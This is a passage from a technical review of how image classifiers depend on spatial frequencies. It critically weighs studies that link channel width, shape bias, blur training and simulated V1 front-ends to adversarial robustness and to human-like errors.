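Across all the networks, peak noise sensitivity was significantly related to accuracy under adversarial attack, but channel width and centre frequency were not. When the researchers split the networks by training, those without adversarial training were more accurate under attack if their channels were narrower, while adversarially trained networks were more accurate if their channels were wider and more sensitive to noise. In the adversarially trained group, the three properties together explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under attack.

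That 66% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The adversarial series has only ten networks, and a straight-line fit with three predictors to ten data points would explain a third of the variance on average even if the predictors were random numbers. If the fit left out the three networks that failed on the grey pictures, seven remain, and random predictors would explain half the variance on average. The networks are also one design at ten levels of one treatment, so they aren't independent cases, and any property that changes steadily with the treatment will correlate with robustness whether or not it contributes to it.

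### Why adversarial training seems to widen the channel

The researchers think the training caused the widening itself, because the networks in the series differ only in how strongly they were trained. They conclude that adversarial training makes a network robust to one kind of attack but more vulnerable to another, noise in bands that people ignore.

The grey, low-contrast test pictures complicate this conclusion. A network that scores 55% on them without noise needs much less noise to fall to 50% than one that scores 90%. A little noise in almost any band will be enough, and the network's channel will look wide for that reason alone. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures, and the three copies trained with the largest budgets (1, 3 and 5) scored too low for the test.

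Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, revised the test to deal with this. They divided each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy on the same pictures without noise, so the threshold became half of the network's noise-free accuracy. They also used all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set for every noise condition, compared with about 30 in the original test, and scored answers against all 1,000 categories. The division was essential. Without it, 27 of their 48 networks had a fitted width of 11,295 octaves, because every noise condition counted as harmful and the curve had no sides.

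The 48 networks are all ResNet-50s that differ only in their training, and they include the same adversarial series. The table compares the two tests and adds Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements of shape bias and accuracy under attack. They used a weak attack, with an L-infinity budget of 0.5/255.

| L2 budget in training | Width, original test | Width, revised test | Shape bias | Accuracy under attack |
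|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 0.22 | 31% |
| 0.03 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.24 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 0.28 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 0.5 | no entry | 7.9 | 0.41 | 64% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 0.48 | 64% |
| 3 | failed | 7.5 | 0.65 | 59% |
| 5 | failed | 7.9 | 0.69 | 54% |

The value of 6.0 comes from the main text of the 2023 paper, despite that network's place on the list of failures.

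The channel still widens after the correction, so low accuracy on grey pictures can't fully explain the widening. The trend is uneven, though. In the original test the channel narrows before it widens, and in the revised test nearly all the change happens between budgets of 0.05 and 0.25. Most of the revised widths are also larger than the six octaves between the lowest and highest bands, so they indicate little more than sensitivity to noise at almost all the frequencies tested.

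A network could become both robust and noise-sensitive because adversarial training uses much smaller changes to the image than the masking test does. Even the weakest masking noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, has an L2 size of about 7.8 in a 224-pixel colour image, larger than any training budget in the series. Training against small perturbations also teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, and at 20% contrast the object itself is faint. This explanation is plausible but untested. Repeating the masking experiment at several contrast levels could test it.

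Across the 76 networks, narrow channels went with strong shape bias. In the adversarial series, however, shape bias rises from 0.21 to 0.69 while the channel gets wider, so a strong shape bias evidently doesn't require a narrow channel.

### Whether a narrower channel would make networks robust

Although adversarial training widens the channel, Subramanian and colleagues suggest that people who want robust networks should look for ways to narrow it. People have narrow channels and are robust, and among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels did better under attack. On this view, adversarial training is an inefficient route to robustness that happens to widen the channel, and a method that narrowed it might do better. The researchers say further experiments are needed to show whether the relationship is causal.

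The correlation among ordinary networks is weak support for this view. The researchers acknowledge that these networks have little adversarial robustness, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between poor scores. The networks with the narrowest channels are also the largest and best trained. Humans are only one case, and they differ from networks in many ways besides the channel.

The attack was also too strong to test how a network handles changes too faint to see. Its L-infinity budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 size of up to 38.8, nearly eight times the largest training budget in the series. Shao and colleagues use a comparable budget, 30/255, only to make a perturbation visible in an illustration, and treat 3/255 as practically invisible.

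When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis at a more common budget of 4/255, the link between width and robustness among adversarially trained networks was no longer significant. They suggest that the attack was too weak to reveal differences between these networks, because even a little adversarial training made them robust to it. This is hard to reconcile with the results in the table, where the network trained with a budget of 0.01 kept only 31% accuracy at 0.5/255. An attack at 4/255 can use every perturbation allowed at 0.5/255, so an effective one should leave that network with at most 31% accuracy. Perhaps the attacks in the 2023 study were weaker than their stated budgets suggest. Whatever the reason, a correlation that is significant at one budget but not at another is a poor basis for a training method.

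The revised test gives more direct evidence against a strong link. Raising the training budget from 0 to 0.03 doubled accuracy under the weak attack, from 19% to 40%, but did not change the measured channel. The gap in accuracy is wider between two other ResNet-50s, DINO, which learned from unlabelled pictures, and NoisyMix, which trained on blended and noisy ones. Their channels are identical in the revised test, 4.74 octaves wide and centred at 38.85 cycles per image, with the same peak sensitivity. Under attack, DINO kept 13% accuracy and NoisyMix kept 51%.

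The test is coarse and may miss a real difference between the two channels, but a difference too small for it to detect would be unlikely to cause such a large gap in robustness. Among the 48 networks, the one with the narrowest channel, 3.71 octaves wide, kept 36%. The most robust network kept 66% and had a channel 7.37 octaves wide.

All of this evidence is correlational, so it can't rule out that deliberately narrowing a network's channel would help. Shao and colleagues tested this directly by training networks to rely on the human channel, and found that this didn't improve robustness and could reduce it.

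### Whether any single bias predicts how well a network generalises

Resistance to adversarial attacks is one form of robustness beyond the training data. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured accuracy on new ordinary photographs, on corrupted or naturally difficult ones, and on drawings, sketches and other renditions of the same objects. They then correlated these scores with shape bias, with the channel, and with a network's ability to recognise pictures from their low or high frequencies alone. All their networks shared one architecture, so differences between architectures could not produce a correlation on their own, as they could in the earlier comparison.

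Many of the earlier correlations disappeared or depended on the type of training. Channel width was still related to generalisation. Narrower channels went with better accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs, while wider ones went with better accuracy under adversarial attack. Centre frequency did not predict generalisation. When Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the 2023 test exactly, they found no reasonable correlation for any channel property unless they restricted the analysis to adversarially trained networks.

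Shape bias did no better. With few exceptions, networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The network trained only on pictures with replaced textures had a shape bias of 0.81 and kept 12% accuracy under attack, compared with 18% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The best performers under attack had a shape bias of around 0.5, but they were all adversarially trained, so their balance of shape and texture may be a by-product of that training.

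Pictures containing only high frequencies look like noise to people, but networks with a slight ability to recognise them tended to do better on most tests, including those with photographs and drawings. The networks most robust to adversarial attack had practically none of this ability. Robustness is therefore several properties, which can require opposite things from a network. Making a network use frequencies more like people do may improve one kind of robustness and reduce another.

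Gavrikov and Keuper don't claim to have ruled out a causal role for any of these biases. Their adversarially trained networks share nearly all training settings, so trends within that group may not apply to other methods. A bias could also matter in combination with others. But the study makes it unlikely that channel width alone explains why some networks generalise and others don't.

### Newer models and brain-like models

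The 2023 comparison may also be out of date on how badly noise affects networks. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) report in a conference abstract, *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, that many newer models do better than people when noise covers part of the frequency spectrum. They attribute this to larger models, much larger datasets and training on more than one kind of data, as well as the usual practice of distorting the training pictures. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

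If the finding is right, it limits what the masking test can show. A model that stays above 50% accuracy at every noise strength has no thresholds, so its channel can't be measured. A model that drops below 50% only under the strongest noise could appear to have a channel as narrow as a person's while using a much wider band. Noisy Student may be a mild example, since it is very large and has the narrowest channel in the 2023 collection. To compare current models with people, researchers would need stronger noise and a measure that separates frequency selectivity from general noise tolerance. Both large comparisons used networks from 2023 or earlier, so the channel widths they measured may not apply to the models of 2026.

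Darvishi Bayazi and colleagues conclude more generally that a model can outperform people on such a benchmark without resembling them, because the benchmark captures only part of human vision. They call for tests that directly measure how closely models align with human vision.

One artificial model has produced a channel of human-like width. In *Revealing spatial-frequency channels in an ensemble encoding model of human fMRI*, Ozcelik, Subramanian and colleagues applied the masking test to a model that predicts how each visual area of the brain responds to a picture in an MRI scanner. They matched the predicted response to each noisy picture with the predicted responses to clean pictures, and found a channel one octave wide in every area of the model, from V1 to areas selective for particular categories. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues later used the same kind of matching on real scans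 and found a width of about two octaves, so the model only roughly matches the brain.

The result shows that an artificial system can have a narrow channel, at least when it is built to imitate the brain. The experiment included no adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show that the narrow channel makes such a system robust.

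## Other ways to find the frequencies a network depends on

Besides adding noise to one band at a time, researchers find out which frequencies matter to a network by filtering frequencies out, scrambling their phases, or computing an adversarial perturbation and looking at its spectrum. They often describe all of these results as the frequencies a network "uses", but the methods measure different things and can rank the same two bands in opposite orders.

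### Filtering, phase scrambling and perturbation spectra

Another method is to filter out a band of frequencies and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. The experimenter takes the Fourier transform of an image, sets the amplitudes in the band to zero and converts the result back into an image. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cut-off, and a high-pass filter keeps those above it. Blurring is a low-pass filter with a gradual cut-off. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a grating with $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$, so in a 224-pixel image it halves the contrast at about $42/\sigma$ cycles per image.

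The result of a filtering test means different things depending on whether the network was also trained on filtered images. If it was trained only on ordinary photographs, the fall in accuracy shows what the network loses without the removed band, although some of the loss may come from the images looking unfamiliar. With filtered images in training, the test shows how much useful information the remaining frequencies hold, which a network trained on ordinary photographs may never have learned to extract.

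Phase scrambling keeps the amplitude of every grating in the band but randomises where its stripes fall. Contours in that band become a cloudy or grainy pattern, but the power spectrum stays the same, so it is less unusual than that of a filtered image. Accuracy can fall both because information is missing and because the new patterns are misleading. Shao and colleagues used scrambling in training, where it makes a network less likely to rely on the band.

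Researchers obtain a perturbation spectrum by attacking a network on many images, subtracting each clean image from its attacked version, and averaging the power of the differences at each frequency. The spectrum shows the frequencies at which small changes do the most damage, but it also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the sign step in an L-infinity attack moves some low-frequency content to high frequencies, which doesn't happen under an L2 constraint. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, take the Fourier transform of the network's gradient with respect to the image, which avoids running a full attack.

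### Why the methods can disagree

Suppose a classifier bases its decision on two numbers, the strength of a coarse pattern in the low band and the strength of a fine pattern in the high band. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "truck" if it is negative. In a picture of a cat, the low band carries a signal of 10 with a weight of 1, and the high band carries a signal of 1 with a weight of 5:

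$$r = 1 \times 10 + 5 \times 1 = 15$$

Filtering out the low band lowers the response by 10, and filtering out the high band lowers it by 5. By this test, the classifier relies mainly on low frequencies, although neither filter changes its classification.

An attacker with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ has to divide it between the bands. The response falls fastest when the perturbation is proportional to the weights:

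$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\frac{(1,\,5)}{\sqrt{1^2+5^2}}$$

The perturbation is five times larger in the high band than in the low band, so it has 25 times as much power there. The signals of 10 and 1 don't appear in the formula. The attack needs a size of only $15/\sqrt{26} \approx 2.9$ to bring the response to zero, compared with about 10 for the image.

| Test | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
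| Fall in response when the band is filtered out | 10 | 5 |
| Average fall when its phase is scrambled | 10 | 5 |
| Largest possible fall when its phase is scrambled | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the power in the best L2 attack | 4% | 96% |
| L2 size needed to reach zero using this band alone | 15 | 3 |

The scrambling figures assume that each band holds a single grating, so a band's contribution varies between its full positive and full negative values and averages zero.

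This classifier uses mostly low frequencies but is most vulnerable at high ones. These results are consistent because filtering measures each frequency's weight multiplied by its signal, while the perturbation spectrum depends only on the weights. Critical-band masking also depends only on the weights if the noise is equally strong in every band.

The example also shows how robustness can change the perturbation's spectrum. The smallest perturbation that brings the response to zero has an L2 size equal to the response divided by the length of the weight vector. This size is greatest when the weights are proportional to the signals. With weights of 10 and 1, an attack on the same picture would need a size of 10.05, and 99% of its power would be in the low band, matching the picture's spectrum.

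Removing the high band entirely would work almost as well here, since an attack would then need a size of 10. Blurring every image would be a less effective defence for real networks, because each band of a photograph contains thousands of patterns, and a network can give large weights to weak patterns at low frequencies too.

### From small images to large ones

The idea that networks are vulnerable because of high frequencies owes much to *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019). They split CIFAR10's 32-pixel images into low- and high-frequency parts at a chosen cut-off and gave both parts to a trained ResNet-18. With the cut-off at 12 cycles per image, the network misclassified the low-frequency part of some images, though it looked almost unchanged to a person, and correctly classified the high-frequency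 part, though it looked nearly blank. The paper shows eight selected examples, which prove that this can happen but not that it is typical.

Wang and colleagues derived a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from such cases. If a network needs fine detail that people don't need to classify a picture correctly, an attacker can fool the network by deleting that detail. The argument is sound, but it requires a budget at least as large as everything deleted, so it has little bearing on attacks with much smaller budgets.

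They also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on complete images. Networks trained on frequencies below 4 cycles per image reached 62% accuracy, and those trained below 12 reached 75%. Networks trained above 4 cycles per image reached 20%, and those trained above 12 reached 10%, which is chance. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered both the training and the test images of ImageNet. Networks given only high-frequency detail that people could barely see reached over 50% accuracy, and those given only blurred globs of colour reached over 30%. High frequencies do contain usable information, but a network trained on them alone may not be able to find it in a complete image, which also contains low frequencies that were absent from its training.

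Yin and colleagues then mapped sensitivity by adding one grating at a time, each with the same L2 size, and recording the error rate. An ordinary CIFAR10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made it much less sensitive at high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive at the lowest. It also reduced accuracy from 86% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast. This drop may help explain why some adversarially trained networks failed on the grey pictures in the masking experiment.

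The perturbation spectra changed in the same direction. In the ordinary network, the perturbations had roughly equal power in every Fourier component. Most of their power was therefore at high frequencies, because there are many more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones. In a 32-pixel image, about 80% of the components lie above 8 cycles per image. In the adversarially trained network, the perturbations had a spectrum like that of natural images, as expected from the linear example.

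Yin and colleagues argued that removing high frequencies, for instance with JPEG compression, would fail as a defense, because an ordinary network is sensitive at nearly every frequency and an attacker can search among the lower ones. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this argument. They smoothed the filters in a network's first layer, which makes it less responsive to fine detail. Accuracy under a PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86% to 63%. Adversarial training gave 40% accuracy under the same attack and 71% on clean images. Reducing sensitivity to high frequencies evidently helps a little, but it accounts for only a small part of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

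Another experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that a spectrum does not fully describe an image change. They trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency gratings, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog and the noise contain the same frequencies, but in different arrangements.

Maiya and colleagues objected that most of the evidence for high-frequency attacks came from CIFAR10. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The CIFAR10 network responded most to high-frequency perturbations before adversarial training and to lower-frequency ones afterwards. For the two ImageNet datasets, the most damaging perturbations were already at low to middle frequencies before adversarial training, and the training concentrated them further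 in that range. The pattern remained when the researchers shrank the ImageNet pictures, used another architecture or switched to L2 attacks, so they attributed it to the data.

They also removed random frequencies from the training images. Removing 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks therefore depended more on low frequencies, which makes it less surprising that attacks revealed weaknesses there.

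Maiya and colleagues define "low" frequencies broadly. They number 64 frequencies, apparently those of an 8 × 8 pixel block, and call the lower half low. In a 224-pixel image, the slowest variation that such a block can hold, apart from its average brightness, is 14 cycles per image, and the lower half includes horizontal or vertical gratings of up to about 84 cycles per image. By this definition, the entire human channel is low-frequency. A network could therefore be vulnerable to detail finer than anything people use and still fit the finding that ImageNet attacks are not mainly high-frequency.

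Later work suggests that the data are only part of the explanation. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the perturbations of a network biased towards low frequencies are more concentrated at low frequencies than those of an ordinary network. Krishnamachari and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. In terms of the linear example, the data supply the signals and training sets the weights. A perturbation spectrum therefore describes a particular trained network rather than adversarial perturbations in general.

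### Training on blurred images

If ordinary training leads networks to depend too much on fine detail, blurring some of the training images should make them depend on it less. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, argued that including blurred images would also make training more natural, since people see sharply only at the centre of gaze and often look at things that are out of focus. They trained eight convolutional architectures in three ways: on sharp images, on mostly sharp images with some blur, and on an equal mix of images with blurs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, the strongest blur halves the contrast at about 5 cycles per image, leaving little more than the layout.

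They then showed gratings to the trained networks and recorded which frequencies each unit responded to most strongly. Units responded most strongly to the highest frequencies in the ordinary networks, to intermediate ones in the networks trained with weak blur, and to the lowest in those trained with strong blur. Weak blur raised shape bias slightly and strong blur raised it a lot, though not to the human level. The blur-trained networks were also more robust to most kinds of noise, blur and image compression.

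Blur training made these networks more shape-biased and more tolerant of distortion, but not more selective. In most of them, individual units responded to a wider range of frequencies after training, especially in the middle layers. This doesn't directly contradict the idea that a narrow channel protects recognition, because the tuning of single units isn't the same as the channel of a whole network. But it shows that moving a network towards lower frequencies and narrowing its range are separate changes, and the benefits of blur training seem to come with the move to lower frequencies.

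The gain in shape bias depends on how strong the blur is. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that mixing blurred and sharp images made networks tolerant of blur but did little or nothing to improve their recognition of global shape, which resembles Jang and Tong's result for weak blur. The same paper found little benefit in training on blurred images first and sharp ones later, as when an infant's vision sharpens.

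In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) obtained much larger effects by imitating infancy more closely. They gathered measurements of how acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25, then altered the training images to match, with each pass through the training set representing about two months of life. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. One version of the new training raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65%. Another reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range, but with some loss of accuracy.

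Blur alone produced only a small part of the increase in shape bias that Lu and colleagues found. Training with blur alone, which imitates the development of acuity, raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41. Imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73, and imitating all three kinds of development together raised it to 0.85. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.73 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

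The researchers imitated poor contrast sensitivity by suppressing the weaker frequency components of each picture. This probably also removes much fine detail, since natural images have less contrast at high frequencies. But unlike blur, it can keep a strong sharp edge and remove a faint coarse texture. It selects by contrast as well as frequency, which may be why it shifts networks towards relying on shape so effectively.

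The order of the stages of development also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them, shape bias was lower after the first 20 simulated months than with the stages in sequence. They also report that the training improved resistance to image corruption and adversarial attacks. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports a similar gain against corruption for networks that learned from unlabelled video with infant-like colour, acuity and continuity. In both cases, training changed several things besides frequency, so the gains can't be credited to a preference for low frequencies alone.

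### Blurring the test images

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images without changing the network. They wanted to explain why Imagen, an image-generating model, had come closer to human behaviour than other models when used as a classifier, a result some had credited to its generative training. They noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes everything above 32 cycles per image.

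They used a benchmark called model-vs-human, which consists of 17 sets of distorted or stylised images in 16 categories. People had seen each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing. One of its scores is error consistency, which measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same images beyond what their accuracies predict. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, two observers who err independently would agree in being right or wrong on a share

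$$p_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of the images. With $p_{\text{obs}}$ for the share on which they actually agree, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement about which images are hard, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two observers who are each right on 72% of the images would agree on about 60% by chance. If they agreed on 75%, their error consistency would be about 0.38. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so a person who calls a bear a dog and a network that calls it an oven count as agreeing.

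The main model was an OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match images with captions. Wolff and colleagues tried several blur strengths and found the highest error consistency at 2.5 pixels. They also shrank images to 64 × 64 and enlarged them again to imitate Imagen.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
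| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred by 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, so there is little need to explain Imagen's score by its generative training. Low-pass filtering also helped nearly all the other models tested. More blur always raised shape bias, but error consistency rose only up to a point and then fell.

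For the learned filter, Wolff and colleagues kept the model fixed and used an optimisation procedure to set how much of each frequency to pass. The procedure could have produced a high-pass or band-pass filter, but it produced one that passes mainly low frequencies. When they imposed high-pass filters instead, accuracy fell sharply and error consistency was low. They fitted the learned filter's 12,544 adjustable values to fewer than 12,000 images and tested it on those same images. They limited overfitting by forcing the filter to be smooth and sparse, but its lead of 0.01 over ordinary blur still means little, and its general shape is more informative.

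OpenCLIP's shape bias may have risen only because blurring removes much of the texture from the test images, with the model weighing shape and texture exactly as it did before. Error consistency is better evidence of human-like behaviour because it improved across all the distortions, though part of the gain may come from the model's accuracy falling to the human level.

None of these scores measures resistance to attack. The benchmark's distortions are fixed in advance, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change to a particular image. Error consistency can rise when a model fails on the same images as people, and the blurred model was less accurate on distorted images than the original. Blur might weaken attacks computed without it, but an attacker who knows about the blur can compute the gradient through it and perturb the frequencies it passes. Wolff and colleagues describe their result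 as in line with the proposal by Subramanian and colleagues that a narrower band would make networks more robust, but they demonstrated only that filtering makes a network's errors more like people's.

### How a low-pass filter fits with a mid-frequency channel

The result seems to conflict with the masking experiments. A blur of 2.5 pixels halves the contrast at about 17 cycles per image and leaves 2% of the contrast at 39.6, the centre of the human channel in the 2023 study. If people recognise objects from 28 to 56 cycles per image, it is odd that a network's errors become more like theirs when blur has removed nearly all the contrast in that range.

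Wolff and colleagues explain their result by proposing that blurring gives the network roughly the image that reaches a person's visual cortex. They base this on the contrast sensitivity function, which gives, for each spatial frequency, the inverse of the faintest contrast at which a person can detect a grating. The function usually peaks at 2 to 4 cycles per degree and falls on both sides. For brief presentations, the peak moves to lower frequencies and the curve resembles a low-pass filter. They calculated the curve for a 200-millisecond presentation and found that the best-fitting Gaussian was a blur of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur with the highest error consistency. Using the curve itself as a filter gave an error consistency of 0.365.

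The match is less exact than it seems. The researchers weighted each frequency by its power in natural images, which falls with the square of the frequency. An error at 1 cycle per degree therefore counts about 170 times as much as one at 13 cycles per degree, which corresponds to 39.6 cycles per image in their 3-degree pictures. The fit is very weak evidence about the frequencies in the original human channel.

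Contrast sensitivity also differs from a recognition channel, because it measures only which gratings people can see on a blank background. In a 3-degree picture, contrast sensitivity usually peaks at 6 to 12 cycles per image, well below any estimate of the channel. People can therefore recognise objects from finer patterns than the ones they see best.

The filter that best matches human errors also doesn't have to match the human channel, because the network behind it is itself more sensitive to some frequencies than others. The networks in the 2023 comparison were less sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies. If OpenCLIP is too, putting a low-pass filter in front of it would remove the highest frequencies it uses and leave a band in the middle, making the whole system band-pass. A masking experiment on the blurred model could test this.

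Brief viewing probably can't explain the difference by itself, because Yancy and colleagues also used a viewing time of 200 milliseconds and still found a narrow channel. The filter would be hard to test at longer viewing times, because people then make so few mistakes that error consistency mostly reflects lapses of attention.

Much of the conflict may come from the frequency labels in the 2023 study. The later analysis of the same data put the human channel at about 19 cycles per image, where a 2.5-pixel blur leaves about 40% of the contrast. If that estimate is right, the blurred network still receives much of the information people use and mainly loses finer detail outside that channel.

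### Contrast sensitivity in current vision models

For the explanation by Wolff and colleagues to work, the unfiltered network should have roughly the contrast sensitivity that people have when they can look for as long as they like. Blur would then correct for the short viewing time. They cite earlier studies that found human-like contrast sensitivity curves in networks.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) question that evidence in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, because the earlier studies trained an extra classifier to compare contrasts, and the classifier itself could have shaped the curve. They tested 45 models with no extra training, including versions of OpenCLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from unlabelled images) and SAM-2 (which outlines objects). For each test, they gave a model two images, such as a plain grey field and the same field with a faint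 grating, and measured the angle between its two internal responses. A larger angle meant that the model distinguished the images better.

No model followed the human curve for faint gratings. DINOv2 was roughly band-pass, as people are, but OpenCLIP responded very irregularly across frequencies. This fits poorly with the idea that OpenCLIP starts with human contrast sensitivity and needs only a correction for viewing time. But scores varied widely between versions of the same model, and this was not the OpenCLIP version whose input Wolff and colleagues blurred, so the result may not apply to theirs.

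Agreement was much better for contrast masking, in which one pattern makes another of similar frequency and orientation harder to see. This tests whether an observer can detect a grating, not whether they can recognise an object through noise. The responses of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP changed with the strength of the masking pattern at about the same rate as human thresholds. Both models also roughly reproduced contrast constancy, people's tendency to see equally strong gratings as equal in contrast whatever their frequency.

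Cai and colleagues suggest that models learn masking because photographs are full of overlapping patterns, whereas barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds are rare in the training data. People's insensitivity to faint fine gratings comes partly from the optics of the eye, which nothing in training pushes a network to reproduce. This would explain why blur can make a network's errors more like people's without retraining, since it adds a limit that the network could not have learned from sharp photographs.

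## Whether frequency preference explains the robustness of brain-guided networks

Blur and infant-like training each give a network a few chosen properties of human vision. Other researchers have copied the visual system more directly, by building a model of a brain area into a network or by training the network to reproduce recorded brain activity. Several of these networks resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks do, and some also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. In a 2026 study, Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether this difference in frequency sensitivity causes the robustness.

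### A simulated V1 at the front of a network

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well 30 trained networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, and how accurate the same networks were under very weak white-box attacks. Networks that predicted the responses better tended to be more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

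They then replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed model of V1, which works in three steps:

1. A bank of Gabor filters processes the image. Each filter responds to a small patch of grating with a particular orientation and frequency. The researchers drew these properties from published measurements of V1 neurons.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which pass on only positive responses. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to a grating wherever its stripes fall.
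3. The model adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response itself, because the number of spikes a real neuron fires varies about that much from one viewing to the next.

The researchers trained the rest of the network on ImageNet in the usual way. The table compares three versions of ResNet-50. Accuracy under attack is averaged over three norms, with L-infinity budgets of up to 1/255 and L2 budgets of up to 0.6.

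| ResNet-50 | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| With the simulated V1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

The simulated V1 nearly matched adversarial training without requiring attacks to be computed during training. However, the strongest L-infinity attack in the test allowed perturbations only a quarter as large as those the adversarially trained network was trained to resist. The network with the simulated V1 also benefited from higher accuracy on clean images. It kept 71% of that accuracy under attack, compared with 84% for the adversarially trained network and 22% for the ordinary one. Dapello, Marques and colleagues accept that adversarial training is still the best defence against the kind of attack it was designed for.

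The V1 model has separate parts, so the researchers could remove one at a time, retrain the network and see what changed. They treated the networks' images as 8 degrees wide, which makes 2 cycles per degree equal to 16 cycles per image.

| Part removed | Change under attack, in percentage points | Change on clean images, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | −4.7 |
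| Filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| Noise | −30.6 | +2.6 |

Removing the high-frequency filters lowered accuracy under attack and accuracy on clean images by roughly the same proportion, so the network kept 71% of its clean accuracy under attack with or without them. If sensitivity to fine detail were the main weakness of these networks, removing the filters should have made them more robust. The choice of frequencies evidently matters far less here than the noise.

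Noise can make a network look robust by making the attacker's gradient unreliable. Dapello, Marques and colleagues therefore averaged ten gradient samples at every step of the attack. When they attacked a network trained with noise but switched the noise off during the attack, more than half of the gain in robustness remained, so training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned. But noise alone isn't enough, since adding it to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full improvement.

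The networks with and without noise predicted V1 responses about equally well, but their accuracy under attack differed by 30 percentage points. A close match to V1 on this test therefore doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Training networks on brain recordings

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise objects while making the responses of its late layers more like recordings from macaque IT, which is late in the visual pathway. According to MIT News, this network identified objects more robustly than one without the neural training.

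Their code, released with *Aligning Model and Primate Late Stage Visual Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), uses a network called CORnet-S and a logarithmic loss based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two systems arrange the same images. Suppose each row of $X$ holds a network's responses to one image, each row of $Y$ holds the neurons' responses to that image, and every column has an average of zero. In its simplest form,

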